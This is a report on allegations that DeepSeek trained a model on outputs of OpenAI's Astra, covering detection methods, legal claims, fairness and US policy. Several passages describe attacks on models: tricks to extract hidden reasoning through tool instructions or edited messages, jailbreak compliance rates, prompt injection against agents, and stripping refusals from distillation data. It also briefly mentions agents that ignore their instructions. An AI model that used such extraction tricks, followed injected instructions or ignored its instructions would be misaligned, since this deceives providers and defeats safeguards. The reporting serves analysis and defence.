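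Later training can also weaken the signal. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on its own style of output, which lowers the probability it gives to text from other sources. The comparison removes this effect only if the effect is about equally strong for both texts. DeepSeek's last stage of training also merges many specialist models, so Astra-like patterns in a single specialist might be faint in the final model. As with the fingerprints, the prompts have to resemble the tasks that DeepSeek would have collected. Terminal and software tasks are the obvious ones to try first.

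#### A stronger test that OpenAI could run

OpenAI could tell much better than outsiders whether V4.1-Flash was trained on Astra's outputs if it has identified accounts it believes collected data for DeepSeek. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* describes an existing method, called dataset inference, that compares a suspect model's performance on a particular training set with its performance on similar data held back from training. OpenAI could do the same with V4.1-Flash, comparing its performance on the Astra responses sent to the suspected accounts with its performance on new, unreleased Astra responses to similar prompts.

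Both sets would come from Astra, so they would have the same style and about the same quality. General improvement in the model and training on public Astra text should make both more predictable by similar amounts. If the responses sent to those accounts were clearly more predictable for V4.1-Flash-1017 than the new ones, but not for the September version, the most natural explanation would be that DeepSeek had trained on those particular responses. Others could check the result only if OpenAI released both sets of text, which it might be reluctant to do if the prompts revealed how it had found the accounts.

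## How OpenAI and DeepSeek responded, and whether such training is wrong

OpenAI's account records and DeepSeek's training data could probably settle the matter, but neither company has published them. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on The Information's article when RYT9 covered it on October 29, and none of them appears to have addressed it directly by early December. The wider argument about training on a competitor's outputs began long before the article, and both sides have explained their positions in detail.

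### What the companies have said since October 28

The silence is weak evidence either way. If the report is true, DeepSeek has an obvious reason not to confirm it, because American officials could use an admission against the company. If it's false, a denial would still invite questions about what data DeepSeek did use, which would be awkward given Anthropic's allegations. OpenAI was preparing a share sale, which usually makes a company careful about public statements. Confirming the report would also have meant admitting that its best model had helped a much cheaper competitor.

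The Chinese government's best-known statements came on September 9, seven weeks before the report, in response to an American advisory that accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, summed up the ministry's position as a flat rejection. It can't count as a denial about V4.1-Flash-1017, which DeepSeek hadn't yet released.

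The closest thing to a reply is OpenAI's November 20 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A news agency story on the post, webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), names no Chinese company. It reports that OpenAI had detected several unauthorised campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

The post also includes figures that change the picture of what DeepSeek could have obtained. OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own models to see how often they would reveal their hidden reasoning:

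| Reasoning the attack tried to extract | Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of the fixes. An attacker could get the model to put its reasoning in the instructions an agent writes to its tools, such as the contents of a file to be saved. OpenAI now scans those instructions before sending them to the customer. An attacker could also edit an earlier message and then ask the model to explain what it had been thinking. OpenAI's system now drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if a customer edits that message.

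So in Astra's first weeks on sale, a determined customer could get its hidden reasoning as well as its final answers. Full reasoning made imitation work in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and Lambert had doubts about distilling Astra partly because OpenAI hid its reasoning. Both points are now weaker evidence against the allegation. However, OpenAI's testers may have known more about the system's weaknesses than an outsider would, and the figures don't show that DeepSeek tried to get the reasoning.

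### The earlier dispute over R1

DeepSeek has faced a similar accusation before. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek, but it didn't publish that evidence at the time. Wildeford recalled in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek. A congressional committee later reached the same conclusion, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

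DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the company's paper on R1. Reviewers had asked about the training data. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, and that R1's base model, V3-Base, had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. But it acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly.

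This answer was better than a general denial because it was specific enough for someone with the right records to disprove. But the reviewers had to rely on DeepSeek's account of what was in the data. The American agencies' 2026 accusation that DeepSeek distilled models to train R1 contradicts that account, and neither side has published enough to settle the disagreement.

The answer about R1 doesn't cover the October upgrade, which came 21 months later, but it shows how precise a useful denial would have to be. If DeepSeek said only that it had trained V4.1-Flash's base model on web pages, that would leave out post-training, where any use of Astra's outputs would most likely have occurred. A full answer would cover the fine-tuning examples, the practice tasks, the criteria and the grading.

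### What OpenAI's terms and DeepSeek's licence allow

Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, customers may not "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI still had this restriction in November 2026, with some exceptions, and Anthropic had a similar one, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The clause is broad because "develop" covers more than training on Astra's answers. It would also apply if DeepSeek had used Astra only to write practice tasks or grade its model's attempts. Read literally, the clause even applies to a company that asks Astra to fix a bug in the software it uses to train a competing model. OpenAI would probably not pursue that case, but the wording would allow it to.

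DeepSeek's terms are much more permissive than OpenAI's. The MIT licence on V4.1-Flash-1017 lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the model, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. When DeepSeek released R1, it said that this permission included distilling R1 to train other models. OpenAI may therefore train on V4.1-Flash-1017's outputs, but OpenAI's terms forbid DeepSeek from training on Astra's.

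That contrast makes DeepSeek look generous, but it doesn't help its legal position, because a company gains no right to someone else's work by giving away its own. The licence also provides V4.1-Flash-1017 "as is", without any guarantee that it is free of other parties' claims. The risk to a business that builds on the model seems small even if OpenAI objected, since the business never promised OpenAI anything about Astra's outputs.

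### Could OpenAI win in court?

AsiaOne points out that distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek broke some other rule, and its chances depend a lot on which rule. This discussion assumes that an American court hears the case and that DeepSeek did use Astra.

#### Breach of contract

OpenAI's most straightforward claim is breach of contract. If DeepSeek's employees opened accounts, accepted the terms and trained a competing model on the outputs, they broke the agreement.

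OpenAI's case for breach of contract is harder to make if DeepSeek bought its access from a reseller. The reseller would have broken its agreement with OpenAI, but DeepSeek might never have made one. OpenAI could then argue that DeepSeek knowingly encouraged the breach, but it would need evidence of what DeepSeek knew.

Even if OpenAI proved a clear breach, it might not recover much money. DeepSeek's tokens cost dozens of times less than OpenAI's, and OpenAI received its normal price for every token used in the training, so it would have to show how many customers left because of Astra's contribution to V4.1-Flash-1017 rather than because of DeepSeek's lower price. Collecting the money from a company in Hangzhou would also be hard. It is also not certain how far terms of use can restrict copying. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright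 Data, a company that collected X users' public posts, partly because X was trying to claim copyright-like control through its terms.

For OpenAI, closing the accounts is much quicker than suing, and it doesn't need a court to do it.

#### Copyright in Astra's answers

Copyright is the weakest claim. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-made picture. Much of what Astra writes by itself may therefore have no copyright. Even when an output is protected, OpenAI's terms transfer to the customer any rights the company has in it.

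OpenAI also has a strategic reason not to sue DeepSeek. Newspapers and authors have sued OpenAI for training on their work, and it argues that such training is fair use. A ruling against DeepSeek for training on Astra's text could weaken that argument.

#### Trade secrets

The strength of this claim depends on what DeepSeek took. A trade secret must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Astra's ordinary answers hardly qualify, because OpenAI sells them to the public, but its hidden reasoning comes much closer.

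OpenAI would then have to show that DeepSeek obtained the reasoning by improper means, such as lying about who it was. The law allows people to study a product to find out how it works, and DeepSeek could argue that asking a model questions counts as such study. OpenAI acknowledged in its September 30 post, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that the people behind the July campaign manipulated the model into repeating its reasoning and didn't break its encryption or get into a database. A court might see this as clever questioning or as a trick to get around a safeguard.

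Compulife v. Newman (2020) is a fairly encouraging precedent for OpenAI. In that case, a federal appeals court considered a program that had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. The court held that collecting quotes on that scale could be improper even though each quote was public. If the same reasoning applied to Astra, the number of exchanges would matter as well as their content.

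The 54% figure could cause OpenAI trouble here. Reasonable protection doesn't have to be perfect, but DeepSeek's lawyers would ask how reasonable the original safeguards were if more than half of the attacks in one of OpenAI's own tests succeeded.

Governments haven't clearly separated acceptable distillation from theft either. In July, American officials meeting Chinese regulators in Chengdu warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects existing American law to be inadequate against coordinated, industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

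### Who pays for the research

Many of the American arguments are about whether the practice is fair, rather than whether it is legal. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, distinguishes such attacks from legitimate use. It defines an attack as an attempt to extract a model's abilities in breach of the provider's terms, without a matching investment in research, computing power or safety. An article in the online journal Just Security argues that labs that avoid this investment erode the economic basis of America's lead in AI.

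Buying a model's outputs can cost far less than training the model. If OpenAI had trained Astra for 60 days on 100,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour (invented figures), the run would have cost $432 million. That is about 250 times the $1.74 million that 100,000 long agent tasks would cost at Astra's list price. If competitors can always follow this cheaply, investors have less reason to fund Astra's successor.

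But DeepSeek would get 100,000 worked tasks for $1.74 million, not Astra itself, so it's fairer to compare that price with the cost of getting similar tasks elsewhere. If programmers took four hours on each at $50 an hour, the set would cost $20 million. DeepSeek would then have saved about $18 million, which is a lot of money but far less than Astra cost to develop.

The size of the saving doesn't settle whether it is unfair, either. Companies are generally free to buy a competitor's product, study it and make something cheaper, and customers benefit when they do. Patents and trade secrets are exceptions that lawmakers created because they thought some inventors needed protection. The American labs are in effect asking for a similar exception for model outputs. That may be justified, but the case for it depends on how much research would not happen without it.

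### Common practice and the labs' own training data

China's Commerce Ministry rejects the idea that distillation is an attack. In September, a spokesperson called it a common and neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

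Chinese researchers have written openly about training models on OpenAI's outputs. The investigation in AsiaOne drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. The researchers probably would not have published these details if they had thought they were stealing. But the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

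Common practice among developers doesn't show that they had permission. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the agencies behind the September advisory themselves described distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. They objected to how Chinese companies used it.

One of the two versions of the double-standard charge is that American companies also distil Chinese models. According to Chen and Li, the Commerce Ministry said in July that many had done so. The comparison fails where a model's licence allows distillation, as DeepSeek's does. It would be stronger for models under the newer Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

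The other version is harder for the American labs to answer. OpenAI and its competitors trained their models on enormous numbers of books, articles and web pages without their authors' consent. A newspaper could complain, as OpenAI does, that a company took its work, avoided the cost of producing it and now competes with it.

One real difference in OpenAI's favor is that its customers make a specific promise before they see any output, while people who publish articles on the open web usually get no such promise from readers. But many websites also have terms that forbid automated collection, which narrows the difference. If OpenAI thinks its terms should bind DeepSeek, it's hard to see why similar terms on a newspaper's website shouldn't bind OpenAI.

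#### Would a ban protect the leaders?

A strict ban would help the companies that already have the best models. Newcomers would have to do without the most useful training material, while OpenAI could still train its next model on Astra's outputs. The advantage would grow as AI wrote more of the world's code and text, because more of the material newcomers might want would come from a few companies.

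Cutting off Chinese models could also hurt small American companies. Chen and Li mention nearly 200 American start-ups that urged their government not to block open Chinese models, because losing access would make the start-ups less competitive. They weren't defending how DeepSeek trains its models, but if distillation makes those models better, the start-ups benefit from it too.

Technical defences also have drawbacks for honest customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning they can't see. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has started ignoring its instructions, so hiding it gives the customer less chance to stop the agent before it does damage. Toner made the broader point to the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their models easy to use.

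These objections are more convincing against a general ban than as a defence of everything distillers do. Someone who pays for a model's answers and trains on them breaks a promise if they agreed not to. Opening accounts under false names and using tricks to extract what a model's owner has tried to hide is deception, and it would be wrong even if distillation were legal. The public accounts of The Information's report don't specify which of these DeepSeek allegedly did.

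### Does distillation strip out safeguards?

American labs also present distillation as a safety problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse some requests, such as helping a stranger break into a company's network. A developer who collects Astra's work on terminal tasks could keep the successful attempts and throw away the refusals. A model trained on what remains would learn how to investigate a network but would have no examples of Astra refusing to do it.

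Webindia123 reports that in OpenAI's internal study, student models trained on another model's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than students trained on summaries of it. This is some evidence that distillation can pass on dangerous skills. But the study compared two kinds of distillation, so it doesn't show how much distillation helps a developer compared with not using it, and it measured the models' skills rather than their safeguards.

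The bigger problem with the argument is that V4.1-Flash-1017 would also lack Astra's safeguards if DeepSeek had made all its October gains by any other method, such as its own reinforcement learning. What the model refuses depends mainly on DeepSeek's safety training. Distillation makes the danger worse only if it lets a developer reach a dangerous level of skill sooner.

#### Tests of DeepSeek's models

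There is good evidence that DeepSeek's earlier models had weak safeguards. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published an evaluation of three of them. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

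These results don't show that distillation was the cause, because the centre compared models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides where their training data came from. The results also predate V4.1-Flash by a year. A more relevant test would be to give the September version and V4.1-Flash-1017 the same malicious requests. If the upgraded model refused much less often, that would fit the labs' argument, although reinforcement learning that rewards a model for finishing tasks could have the same effect.

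Open weights probably matter more than distillation here. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House's China committee that anyone could strip the safeguards from a powerful open model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars of computing. The same should be true of DeepSeek's models, however carefully the company trained them to refuse harmful requests.

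The House report also describes attacks on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. CNAS, the think tank that wrote about China's chip shortage, described a unit of the Chinese military working with a company on a DeepSeek-powered system for psychological warfare. Both are reasons to worry about how people use DeepSeek's models, but they aren't evidence about the October upgrade, because the bank attacks happened in late September and early October and CNAS wrote in June.

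### What Washington has done about distillation

By the time The Information published its report, the American government had spent six months warning about distillation but had punished no one for it. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to Security Management, he planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practices with them. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs. In a follow-up to its own earlier memo, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for a policy linking distillation to chip exports.

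Congress began work on a law at about the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April as part of an export-control package, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

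The National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency were much more specific in their September 8 advisory. They accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). People familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

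The government could have gone further by putting the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so over distillation as of mid-October.

#### After the report

Two government actions followed within four weeks, but there's little sign that the report caused either. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective November 19, on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as closing a gap in export controls. The rule restricts computing power whether or not a company distils American models.

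The House committees, which had begun their investigation in April, published their joint report the next day. They found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible.

The chip rule could still change how much distillation matters, because a lab with less computing power has more reason to learn from a stronger model. OpenAI and Anthropic are also making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as facing both pressures at once.

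The most detailed account of the effects is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published on November 26. Two people told its reporters that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One of them blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

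This is weak evidence that the defences are slowing Chinese labs. The link to distillation comes from one unnamed person talking about one model, and Moonshot's estimate is about chips. Large models are often late for ordinary reasons. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, so its work had not stopped. If the account is right, though, it suggests that Zhipu relied quite heavily on the outputs of American models, and that some researchers have underestimated how much distillation matters to such labs.

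It's unclear whether any of this applies to DeepSeek. The subheading of The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies whose flagship models have stalled, but the article's summary gives only GLM-5.5 as an example. DeepSeek hasn't released the promised V4.1-Pro, which would fit such a delay, but it may just not have finished the model.
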